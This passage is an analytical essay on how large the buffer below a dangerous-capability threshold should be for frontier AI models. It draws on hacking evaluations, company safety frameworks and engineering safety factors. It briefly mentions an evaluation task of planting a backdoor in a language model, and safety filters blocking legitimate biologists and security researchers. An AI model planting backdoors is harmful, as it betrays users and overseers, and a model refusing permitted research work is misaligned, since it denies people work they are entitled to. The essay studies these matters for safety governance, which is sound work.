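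The choice of task mattered at least as much. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's "Apprentice" hacking puzzles, about the same as Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models. An assessor who relied on such short, isolated puzzles could have missed the jump. The capability also kept growing after AISI's first report. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

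### How surprising was it?

Forecasters did not expect the jump in capability. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, both substantially exceeded its trend for hacking, even the steeper version from February. The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* admits that its author's previous article on the pace of AI completely failed to anticipate the jump.

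Software forecasts had started to look too low even earlier. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a best time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The model had probably come close to the figure projected for December seven months early, but nobody could tell how close. METR had not updated its page again by 6 October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

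Anthropic tried to measure how much progress had sped up, using its own version of the capability index. It fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. *Over eight months of progress in two* interprets the lower ratio as a rise from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and the higher as a rise from 15.7 to 67.4, with the break at Opus 4.6. A break at Opus 4.6 leaves only two models on the later line, so the higher ratio deserves little weight. The post's title comes from multiplying the two months between those models by 4.28. The post also estimates from the published graph that the score rose by about 8 points, which would be only six months of progress at the earlier pace. Anthropic warned that few benchmarks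 were hard enough to measure the new model well, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could change its score.

The jump looks smaller still on Epoch AI's public index. The index has no score for Mythos Preview, but it includes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June. Extending a straight line from o1-mini in September 2024 through GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 gives a best score of about 162.5 by Fable 5's release, and Fable 5 scored 162.5. If Mythos Preview was already that capable in April, it was about two months ahead of the industry's trend. Part of Anthropic's leap may have been catching up, since its Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 when it came out in February and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 a month later.

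General capability across the industry stayed close to its trend in the first half of 2026, while the ability to carry out complete cyberattacks went from almost nonexistent to fairly reliable. An accurate forecast of general capability could therefore have given assessors no warning of this change.

### A one-off break or a faster trend?

Anthropic attributed its index gains to particular advances that human researchers made without much help from AI. It gave the details to outside reviewers but not to the public. If that explanation is right, the jump could be a one-off. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cautions that a recent jump on agentic tasks is a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might have caused it. But GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview.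 A private discovery at one company doesn't easily explain why two companies reached that level within weeks of each other.

Later models are better evidence of whether capability growth has permanently sped up than any argument about the first model. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased successor, Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to passages quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), it did not show a jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That fits a one-off jump better than a permanently steeper trend. But Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release, so it may not be the most capable model the company could have built.

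The trend could still become steeper. Anthropic's August report also mentioned signs that automated research was accelerating. According to Globaia's summary, METR examined the company's research in October and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the following 12 months. METR considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. This was a subjective judgement about one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

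### Would biology tests give warning?

Most of the evidence on continuity comes from programming, mathematics and hacking. Computers can check answers in these fields, so AI performance is easy to measure and to improve through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to verify. AI capabilities in biology might therefore grow more slowly, but assessors also have far fewer measurements there with which to notice a change of pace.

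In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance. His doubt is well founded. Testers can have a model attempt an exploit hundreds of times and count the successes, but much of the evidence on biological weapons comes from small trials and expert opinion about a single model. That evidence can support a judgment about the current model without showing how close the next one is to the threshold.

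Assessors could get more warning by scoring each stage of a biological task separately and tracking the weakest stage from model to model. A model that can do everything except one difficult laboratory stage may look safe on a test of the whole task, even though it may need only one improvement to become dangerous.

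## How large should the buffer below a capability threshold be?

A warning is useful only if the developer still has time to act. How early it comes depends on the buffer between the alert threshold and the capability threshold. In the invented hacking test at the start, the buffer was in percentage points, but developers who spaced their tests by effective compute expressed it as a ratio. With a 6× buffer, the alert should come while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the capability threshold.

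### The minimum buffer

Suppose a model scores just below the alert threshold, so nobody acts. Its effective compute grows by a factor of k before the next test, which does raise the alarm. While testers finish their work and the company puts safeguards in place, capability grows by another factor, r. All along, the model could do more than the tests showed, by a factor of h, because the testers missed some headroom. The safeguards will be ready in time only if the buffer B satisfies

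B ≥ k × r × h

With a test at every 4× increase, 1.5× growth during testing and response, and 2× headroom, the buffer has to be at least 12× (4 × 1.5 × 2). A developer who matched the buffer to the testing interval alone would choose 4×, a third of what is needed. The same formula gives the longest safe testing interval for a fixed buffer. With a 6× buffer and the same growth and headroom, the developer would have to test at every 2× increase.

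The response factor, r, depends heavily on whether the company stops training when the alarm sounds. If effective compute grows 9× a year, it grows 1.2× during a month of testing. A company that then pauses has an r of 1.2, while one that trains for another six months as it builds its safeguards has an r of 3.6. With k at 4 and h at 2, the first company needs a buffer of just under 10× and the second needs 29×. A company that credibly commits to pausing can therefore use a much smaller buffer.

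### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every 4× increase in effective compute and a 6× buffer below the capability threshold. Because effective compute can grow 4× between tests, only a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) remains to cover both growth during testing and any capability the tests failed to elicit.

At 9× a year, growth of 1.5× takes about 2.2 months, which is enough time for most tests. During a large training run, it can take much less. In the 80-day run described earlier, the model goes from 4× to 6× in ten days. If testing began at 4× and took a month, the model would be at 10× when the testers reported, and a 6× buffer would have been too small even with perfect elicitation.

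Two other parts of the policy helped. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model set off the alarm before the next level of security was ready, which limited r. It also built some headroom into the capability threshold. A model reached the threshold if it was dangerous either immediately or after post-training work that cost less than 1% of its training, using the best techniques Anthropic knew of. Testers who applied this definition properly would already have included the known techniques in their results. The remaining 1.5× therefore didn't have to cover all of the 5- to 20-fold gains from the earlier survey, only gains from techniques that testers skipped or that nobody had invented yet.

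A factor of 1.5 was still too small to cover that. Some of Anthropic's early evaluations did not let the model reason step by step, and cautious estimates of the gain from that technique alone ranged from 1.2× to 2× on most benchmarks. A year after the policy appeared, training models to reason brought a gain of around tenfold on maths and science. The table shows the buffer that a 4× testing interval requires for different amounts of missed headroom.

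| Missed headroom | Buffer if testing takes no time | Buffer with 1.5× growth during testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4× | 6× |
| 1.2× | 4.8× | 7.2× |
| 2× | 8× | 12× |
| 5× | 20× | 30× |
| 10× | 40× | 60× |

The published buffer matches the top row, which assumes that testers miss nothing. Anthropic seems to have recognized this problem, because it wrote in the policy that higher levels of risk might require a more conservative buffer to allow for advances in post-training and elicitation.

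It is also doubtful that the alarm sat 6× below the threshold. For autonomous capabilities, Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, such as planting a backdoor in an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the alarm was triggered if it passed at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five. Anthropic described this 50% mark as a conservative choice that implemented the buffer, but it gave no calculation linking half the tasks to a sixfold difference in effective compute. Elsewhere, the policy uses a 50% success rate on the same tasks to define the capability threshold. On a literal reading, the alarm and the capability threshold were therefore the same, and there was no buffer. The tasks were simpler precursors of real autonomous replication, so there was probably some gap between passing them and posing a danger, but nobody had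 measured it.

Chance also reduces the buffer. Anthropic thought that a model with a 10% success rate on a task could easily be improved, and meant such a model to pass. With ten independent tries, it passes a given task 65% of the time. If it has the same success rate on all five tasks, it has only a 77% chance of passing the three or more needed to trigger the alarm, so the evaluation misses it nearly one time in four.

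### How much confidence should the buffer give?

So far, each factor has been a single number. In practice a developer knows k fairly well, because it chooses the interval, but can only estimate r and h. Because the factors multiply, it is convenient to assume that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. The buffer that is large enough with a given level of confidence is then

B = k × r₀ × h₀ × e^(z × √(σᵣ² + σₕ²))

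where r₀ and h₀ are the middle estimates, the σ terms are the standard deviations of their logarithms, and z comes from the normal distribution (1.28 for 90% confidence, 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%).

Suppose the interval is 4× and the middle estimates are 1.5 for r and 2 for h. The developer thinks each estimate has about a two-in-three chance of being right to within a certain factor, which is 1.3 for r and 2 for h. The last column shows what happens if research narrows the uncertainty about h to a factor of 1.4.

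| Confidence that the buffer is large enough | h uncertain by a factor of 2 | h uncertain by a factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12× | 12× |
| 90% | 31× | 21× |
| 95% | 41× | 24× |
| 99% | 67× | 32× |

On these invented estimates, a 6× buffer would be large enough only about 17% of the time. This is the worst case, in which the last model scored just under the alert threshold. A model that scored well below it would have more room. But the table also assumes that very large surprises are rare, and the recent record of hacking ability gives little reason to trust that assumption.

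At 99% confidence, narrowing the uncertainty about headroom (h) cuts the required buffer from 67× to 32×, about as much as testing twice as often, which would cut it to 34×. A developer with a fixed testing budget might therefore do better to spend part of it on estimating how much its past tests missed.

### When the tests themselves miss danger

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how imperfect tests delay a warning. In the model, danger lies on a single scale and each test checks for it at a particular level. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger. No test gives a false alarm, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

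How far it falls short depends on how well the tests cover the levels just below the model's true one. If the detection rate is a constant s per unit of danger, the chance that testers find nothing in the top d units of the model's range is

e^(−s × d)

and the estimate falls short by 1/s on average, once the model is well up the scale.

In the main example, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and the capability threshold is at 5. One set of tests has four times the detection rate of the other, and the published results are consistent with rates of 2 and 0.5. If danger rises by one unit per time step, the better tests detect the crossing half a step late on average, and the weaker tests one and a half steps late. The weaker tests also have a just under 10% chance of not detecting it before danger reaches the top of the scale.

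Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators have few tests for danger above level 6, so the detection rate drops to 0.1 there. The weaker tests now miss the threshold crossing 40% of the time, and the better ones about 10%. If the threshold is above level 6, both miss it more than 80% of the time. Concentrating the tests on the highest levels doesn't solve the problem, because testers then have little idea how close a model is to the threshold until it has crossed it.

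A developer can also use the model to size a buffer. To have a 95% chance of finding something after an AI model passes the alert threshold but before it crosses the capability threshold, the developer needs e^(−s × d) to be 0.05 or less, so the buffer's width, d, must be at least 3/s. That is 1.5 units with the better tests and 6 with the weaker ones. The capability threshold is only 5 units above the bottom of the scale, so no buffer is wide enough to give a 95% chance with the weaker tests.

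These numbers are illustrative, and real dangers can't all be measured on one scale. A model might be excellent at designing an attack but unable to carry it out. Regardless of the exact numbers, Bova and colleagues advise developers to divide their effort between tests close to the level of current models and tests for more severe dangers, so that they can track progress and still detect a threshold crossing soon after it happens.

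### Google's alerts

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds, which should give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level. These thresholds follow the same logic as the inequality but without numbers, and they can draw on expert judgement and other information as well as test scores. The 2026 version also added tracked capability levels, which mark significant risks below the critical ones, for weapons and for AI research and misalignment.

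Several Gemini models have reached Google's alert thresholds. In spring 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the one for cyberattacks. It thought that revisions within the next few months might reach the critical level, and sped up its work on safeguards. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in November, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so later. ConductAtlas describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as more capable in this area than its predecessor.

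An outsider can't tell how much of the long gap between alert and crossing came from a generous buffer and how much from a change in what counts as crossing. Google had notice well before any of these models became dangerous enough to need the strongest safeguards, and used the time to prepare, so on an optimistic reading the buffer worked. But Google also changed its framework during the gap. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates the third version to September 2025, between the first cyber alert and the second. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, that version merged two separate cyber thresholds, which had included quantitative benchmarks, into one shared definition.

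If Google investigates an alert and decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may also update the alert threshold so that the buffer "remains appropriate". This is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious. Google can also adjust a threshold in the other direction if progress has been too fast for the buffer. However, a company under pressure to release a model has a strong incentive to conclude that the threshold was too cautious. Bova and colleagues list this kind of motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing, especially under a tight deadline.

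### Safeguards when nobody can rule out danger

From 2024 to early 2026, Anthropic required testers to show that a model was unlikely to cross a threshold "absent surprising advances", rather than setting a fixed buffer. Its May 2025 policy limits this rule to enhancements that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. The margin was meant to cover the months after testing, when a customer might fine-tune the model through Anthropic's service or a thief might modify a stolen copy. Testers also had to forecast informally how much better the model would do by the next full round of tests.

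This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. A poor test that finds nothing would clear a model under a fixed buffer, but under Anthropic's rule it should fail to show that the model is safe, so the stronger safeguards would apply. The rule's weak point is the word "surprising", which sets a level of confidence without stating it. A developer that is surprised only by a tenfold gain needs far more headroom than one that is surprised by a twofold gain. Anthropic admitted that estimating these future effects was very difficult.

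In the same policy, Anthropic predicted that there might be a substantial period in which it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but also could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction. That period began eight days after that version of the policy took effect, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, kept the ordinary safeguards.

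OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and run programs. Its capability threshold was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached this threshold, but it applied the corresponding safeguards anyway.

By 2026 Anthropic had extended such safeguards to its smaller models, releasing Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as the larger Claude Opus 5. Once a company has built safeguards, extending them to another model may be easier than proving that the model doesn't need them.

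This kind of precaution only works up to the next threshold. Under the May 2025 policy, whenever Anthropic gave a model the stronger safeguards, it also had to check that the model did not need the level above. The company could then stop arguing about the buffer below the first threshold, but it immediately needed one below the next, for which the safeguards might not exist yet.

### Does anyone calculate the margin?

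Developers can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a severe risk is acceptable, but it doesn't specify the margin's size. The margin must suit the risk and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's example for the source of the risk is capability improvements after the assessment. Testers may also have elicited too little of the model's capability, similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

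The first two areas correspond closely to the growth and headroom factors in the inequality. The third extends beyond the inequality, because a capability buffer does not protect against a filter that fails. The reference to past accuracy is probably the most useful part of the wording, because a developer that had recorded how far its earlier assessments fell short could use those records to estimate h and its uncertainty. A framework in an archive at METR (2025) also uses the Code's term "systemic risk tiers" and applies safety margins "based on uncertainty levels". This is the right principle, but turning it into a buffer requires an actual estimate of the uncertainty.

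Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI looked for such estimates in the safety frameworks of 12 companies. One of their 65 criteria covers how a company accounts for post-training enhancements. A company could score well by describing its method, by stating its margin for later enhancements and justifying it with forecasts based on past progress, or by doing both. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Anthropic got credit for its headroom rule but lost marks for considering only widely accessible techniques without explaining why it left out others. Microsoft got credit for promising to reassess models at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools.

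Another criterion is whether companies justify the match between their thresholds and their safeguards, with a stated level of confidence and possibly a safety margin. No company scored above 50% on that either, and half scored 10% or less. These ratings involve subjective judgement, and they cover what companies wrote in their frameworks, not what their staff did. A company could have calculated a margin and kept it private, so the usual summary of this criticism, that developers assert their buffers instead of calculating them, is a little too broad. But a margin that nobody outside the company can check gives the public little reassurance, even if it was calculated carefully.

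The developers' own documents contain a defence, though not one written in reply to SaferAI. Anthropic says that the research needed to estimate future enhancements doesn't exist yet. Google likewise says that the science of risk assessment is still developing and that its judgements will often be partly subjective. Stelling and colleagues partly agree. They found that the gap between typical and best practice was smallest in risk analysis. They suggest that the industry may lack mature methods for risk analysis, whereas in governance it has not adopted methods that other industries use.

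This defence explains why a developer can't give a precise buffer, but it doesn't justify giving none. A developer could publish a rough range for each factor and the level of confidence it wants, so that outsiders could dispute the inputs. Anthropic's 6× buffer was probably too small, but the company also published the 4× interval between evaluations, so anyone could divide one by the other and see the problem. The rule "absent surprising advances" was better in principle but gave critics much less to check.

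### The cost of an early alarm

A very large buffer would avoid most late warnings, but it would also put safeguards on many models that don't need them. The downside depends on how the company responds to a warning. Extra testing takes weeks of expert time, filters sometimes block legitimate biologists and security researchers, and a pause in training can make a company lose its lead over competitors.

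A simple rule can balance these costs against the danger. Let p be the chance that a model will cross the capability threshold before the next test, F the cost of unnecessary safeguards and M the cost of a crossing without safeguards. Acting early is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

The developer should act once p exceeds 10% if crossing the threshold without safeguards would be 9 times as bad as having unnecessary safeguards, or once p exceeds 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. In the uncertainty example above, these cutoffs correspond to buffers of 31× and 67×.

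At growth of 9× a year, a 31× buffer triggers the alarm about 19 months before the threshold and a 67× buffer about 23 months before. Going from 90% to 99% confidence therefore adds about four months of early safeguards. Even a 6× buffer triggers the alarm almost ten months ahead. For dangers on the scale of a biological attack, the burden of four more months of filters seems unlikely to outweigh a tenfold reduction in the chance of being late. The argument is weaker if the alarm leads to a pause in training, because each extra month is then much more burdensome.

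Developers can make false alarms less disruptive by preparing safeguards before test results require them. Opus 4 was a relatively easy case because Anthropic had the stronger safeguards ready at release. If they had been a year away, Anthropic would have had to choose between a long delay and an optimistic reading of the evidence.

False alarms also weaken the response to later alarms, a problem Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to address in advance. If a model set off the alarm before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had been overly conservative, with a buffer of more than 6×, it had to design new tests and amend the policy before training resumed. This procedure allows honest corrections but makes them slow and visible. If a model already on sale turned out to have been under-elicited and could pass the tests, Anthropic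 would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

### When models reach the top of the tests

All of these methods require a test on which a better model scores noticeably higher. Under the formula behind the capability index, a test stops meeting this requirement when models complete nearly all of its tasks. Take a benchmark of 100 tasks with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 130 on the index completes 27 tasks on average and a model at 140 completes 50, so a buffer of ten index points is 23 tasks wide. A model at 170 completes 95 tasks and a model at 180 completes 98, so the same ten points are only three tasks wide. The standard error of the score is about two tasks, so the test can hardly detect the difference between these two models.

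A developer can write harder tests, but experts must work out how scores on each new test relate to danger, and their work quickly goes out of date. This problem has already affected the hacking and software tests described earlier when they are used on the strongest models of 2026. A high score on an easy test can still show that the developer should act, but not how much of the buffer below the next threshold is left.

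Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. One reason it gave, according to AINews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, was that two years of experience had shown growing uncertainty about when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The new policy relies on risk reports every three to six months, with outside review under some conditions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the policy's goals and promises included no hard commitments.

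Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, but point out that the new version dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. In the inequality, that promise kept growth after an alarm close to 1×. Without it, r depends on how fast Anthropic can build safeguards while its models continue to improve. The company therefore needs a larger buffer, but its tests have become less able to measure one.

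## What do engineering safety factors teach about capability buffers?

Engineers have had to choose margins under uncertainty for much longer than AI developers have. Their usual tool is the safety factor, which compares what a structure can carry with the largest load they expect it to meet:

safety factor = strength / expected load

A bridge that would fail at 200 tonnes and should never carry more than 100 has a safety factor of 2. Strictly speaking, its safety margin is the difference, 100 tonnes. A capability buffer stated as a multiple of effective compute is therefore a factor, while one stated in percentage points is a margin. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, dates the first known use of the term "safety factor" to an engineering manual of 1858. By the 1860s a German railway engineer was recommending a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

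For large passenger aircraft, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a safety factor of 1.5. If the highest load expected on a wing in service is 100 tonnes, the wing has to withstand 150. Some guidelines for concrete dams require a factor of 3 against sliding in normal conditions, and a few accept 2 if engineers have tested the materials, though no analysis of the uncertainties supports that particular reduction. Extra strength adds weight that an aircraft has to lift, so its designers have a good reason to study the loads closely and keep the factor low.

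Whether a safety factor is large enough depends on how much the load can grow. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer looks generous compared with these engineering factors, but nobody expects the load on a wing to grow ninefold in a year.

### What the factor has to cover

Hansson, a philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, lists five sources of failure that safety factors compensate for: higher loads than expected, weaker material than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe the first two with statistics. The others are mistakes in the engineers' knowledge, and Hansson doubts that a calculation can correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

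The inequality for AI buffers covers less than this. It has terms for growth and missed headroom, but none for a capability threshold set in the wrong place. If experts think a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on a hacking test, but the true figure is 45%, a developer could estimate growth and headroom perfectly and still act too late.

Human error is hard to cover with any safety factor. The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argued that too much attention to the exact size of safety factors hides the main danger to the public, which is gross error in design or construction. AI testing is also prone to gross errors. For example, a restrictive prompt left GPT-4 Turbo at 5% on Meta's test, an error too large for any plausible buffer to cover. METR's idea of having a second team try to beat the first team's score is a better remedy than a larger buffer.

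### Same factor, different odds

A safety factor compares two single figures, but both strength and load vary. Probabilistic design takes the variation into account through the reliability index:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, the probability of failure is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean. In the invented structures below, "spread" is the standard deviation.

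| Structure | Mean load (spread) | Mean strength (spread) | Safety factor | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (6) | 150 (8) | 1.5 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| B | 100 (15) | 150 (20) | 1.5 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| C | 100 (30) | 200 (40) | 2.0 | 2 | 1 in 44 |

For structure A, β is 50 / √(64 + 36) = 5. Structure B has the same safety factor but is about 80,000 times as likely to fail. Structure C has a larger safety factor than B but is no safer.

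Building codes partly deal with this by starting from cautious values instead of averages. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, say these are usually a strength that only 5% of samples fall below and a load that only 5% of cases exceed. The designer then applies a separate "partial" factor to each. For structure A, the cautious strength is 137 and the cautious load is 110, a ratio of 1.25. For structure B, they are 117 and 125, so the design fails even before the designer applies a safety factor.

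AI developers could borrow this step directly. Suppose a model scores 45% and the best estimate of the capability threshold is 60%, a gap of 15 points. If better elicitation could plausibly raise the score to 55%, and some experts would put the threshold at 50%, the gap between these cautious values is minus 5 points. A developer that reports only the best estimates would call the 15-point gap a comfortable buffer.

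### Ten times ten

Toxicologists can't find a safe dose by giving people a chemical until they fall ill, so they start from animals. They take the highest dose that had no observed harmful effect and divide it by a series of uncertainty factors:

human limit = animal dose / (U_A × U_H × U_S × U_D × M)

U_A covers the difference between animals and people, and U_H covers unusually sensitive people, such as pregnant women. Both are commonly 10. U_S covers the use of a short study to judge lifelong exposure, U_D covers missing kinds of study, and experts set M by judgement. If rats tolerate 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, the two factors of 10 reduce the human limit to 0.5 mg per kilogram. If the rat study lasted only 90 days, a further factor of 3 would lower it to about 0.17 mg per kilogram.

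Toxicologists assign a separate number to each kind of uncertainty, so a critic can dispute one without rejecting the rest. They also use default values when they lack data. An AI developer could likewise assume, say, fivefold headroom until it has measured the real figure. This would encourage developers to measure headroom, which they have a reason to avoid if they can leave the term out.

Multiplying the factors is more cautious than it may seem. Suppose that people are typically as sensitive as rats, and that a factor of 10 for differences between species and another factor of 10 for sensitive groups are each enough for 95% of chemicals. If the two differences are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor of 100 is enough for 99% of chemicals. A factor of 26 would be enough for 95%.

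But default values can also be too small. In an invented example from Clausen and Cantwell, rats tolerate 4 mg of a substance, and the standard factor of 10 for differences between species puts the human limit at 0.4 mg. A statistical analysis of the same evidence finds that the limit could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 33 mg, because humans might be as much as 13 times as sensitive as rats. The data therefore don't support a firm limit of 0.4 mg. Further research can also justify a larger factor, if it shows that people are that sensitive.

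In *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (2006), Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson found no signs that engineers and toxicologists had ever discussed their safety factors with each other, although they had similar problems.

### Should probabilities replace factors?

The table of structures gives strong reason to drop safety factors and design for a stated probability of failure instead. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues for this on the grounds that the ratio of strength to load is a statistical distribution, and no single value of it has engineering significance. The Netherlands has gone a long way in this direction. According to Marijnissen (2019), it replaced its national flood standards, which were based on water levels, with a fully probabilistic approach in January 2017.

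Hansson's main objection is that many dangers have no meaningful probability. He separates risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where the probabilities and sometimes even the possible outcomes are unknown. A safety factor gives some protection against both, while a calculated probability covers only what somebody thought to include.

Even when variation is ordinary, engineers struggle to estimate the chance of rare failures because they have few measurements of extreme values. Suppose beams carry a fixed load of 100 and their strength averages 150, with a standard deviation of 10. If strength follows a normal distribution, about one beam in 3.5 million fails. If it follows a lognormal distribution, which is slightly lopsided, about one in 1.4 billion fails. Yet both distributions put about 16% of beams below a strength of 140, so engineers could not use an ordinary batch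 of tests to choose between these failure rates, which differ 400-fold.

Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster. The argument is persuasive for lifeboats, but one could justify any precaution this way, however small the calculated risk, so someone still has to decide how much protection is enough.

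Doorn and Hansson, in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilities help engineers set priorities and judge how much a safety measure helps, but safety factors are still indispensable for dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) had already proposed combining them, using an allowable level of risk and a separate factor for imperfect knowledge. Europe's structural codes now combine them differently, setting reliability targets and prescribing partial factors intended to meet them, which designers can use without doing the full probabilistic calculation.

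Some governance researchers recommend a similar arrangement for AI, in which companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds. This seems the most sensible use of probabilities for now. Rough estimates can show that a buffer is far too small, as they did for the sixfold buffer, even if only their first digit is reliable.

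### The O-rings on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until it was cut one full radius deep, so officials concluded that there was "a safety factor of three".

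In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared this to a new bridge that cracks under its expected load. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam, the bridge has no safety factor, rather than a safety factor of three, because the designers didn't intend the beam to crack at all. Nobody understood what controlled the erosion, and it varied from flight to flight, so erosion on the next flight could easily be three times as deep.

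NASA had a formula for the erosion, but its engineers had fitted it to data without understanding the process. Some measurements were twice the fitted value and others were half of it. Erosion predicted to reach one-third of the radius could therefore reach two-thirds from that source of error alone, which would have used up half of the supposed margin.

Feynman found the same drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule was to certify an engine for half the time that two sample engines had run without failure. Turbine blades in one test engine had cracked by 1,375 seconds at full power, so a limit of about 690 seconds would have followed the spirit of the rule. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds and defended it as conservative because another engine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Officials also argued that a crack wasn't a failure unless the blade broke.

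An alert threshold is meant to be crossed before danger arrives, whereas O-rings were never meant to erode, so Google's continued release of Gemini models after they passed its alert threshold is not a close equivalent to accepting O-ring erosion. A closer equivalent is a result that the developer didn't predict. If a developer expects a score of 32% and the model gets 50%, the remaining 10 points below a threshold of 60% are not reliable protection, because the result shows that the developer doesn't understand how fast the capability grows. A surprise of that size is a reason to widen the buffer even when the model stays below the threshold. A developer that instead moves the threshold after a surprise should have to explain what it now understands that it didn't before.

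### Where the comparison breaks down

In AI, the model's capability corresponds to the load, and the level at which existing safeguards become inadequate corresponds to the strength. Engineers measure load and strength in the same physical units, but capability has no such unit, so the size of the factor depends on how one measures capability. If a model solves 20% of a set of tasks and the threshold is 30%, the factor is 1.5 by successes (30% / 20%) but only 1.14 by failures (80% / 70%). A safety factor taken from a building code therefore has no definite meaning when applied to a test score.

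Structural models and capability tests also tend to err in opposite directions. The models in structural codes are kept simple, and TUM's *Structural design code of the 21th century* notes that the simplifications are often conservative, which leaves buildings with "hidden safety". A capability test, by contrast, puts a lower bound on what a model can do, not an upper one, as Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Part of an AI developer's buffer is therefore used up before release by capabilities the tests missed, whereas an engineer's safety factor often adds to an existing reserve.

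Attackers look for the weakest point in a system, while the wind load on a building doesn't depend on which beam is weakest. Structure B in the table had a 1 in 44 chance of failing under a load that nobody had chosen to make it fail. An attacker who can try 100 independent ways past a safeguard, each with the same 1 in 44 chance of success, gets through 90% of the time. A larger capability buffer does little about this, which is one reason to have several safeguards that don't share a weakness.

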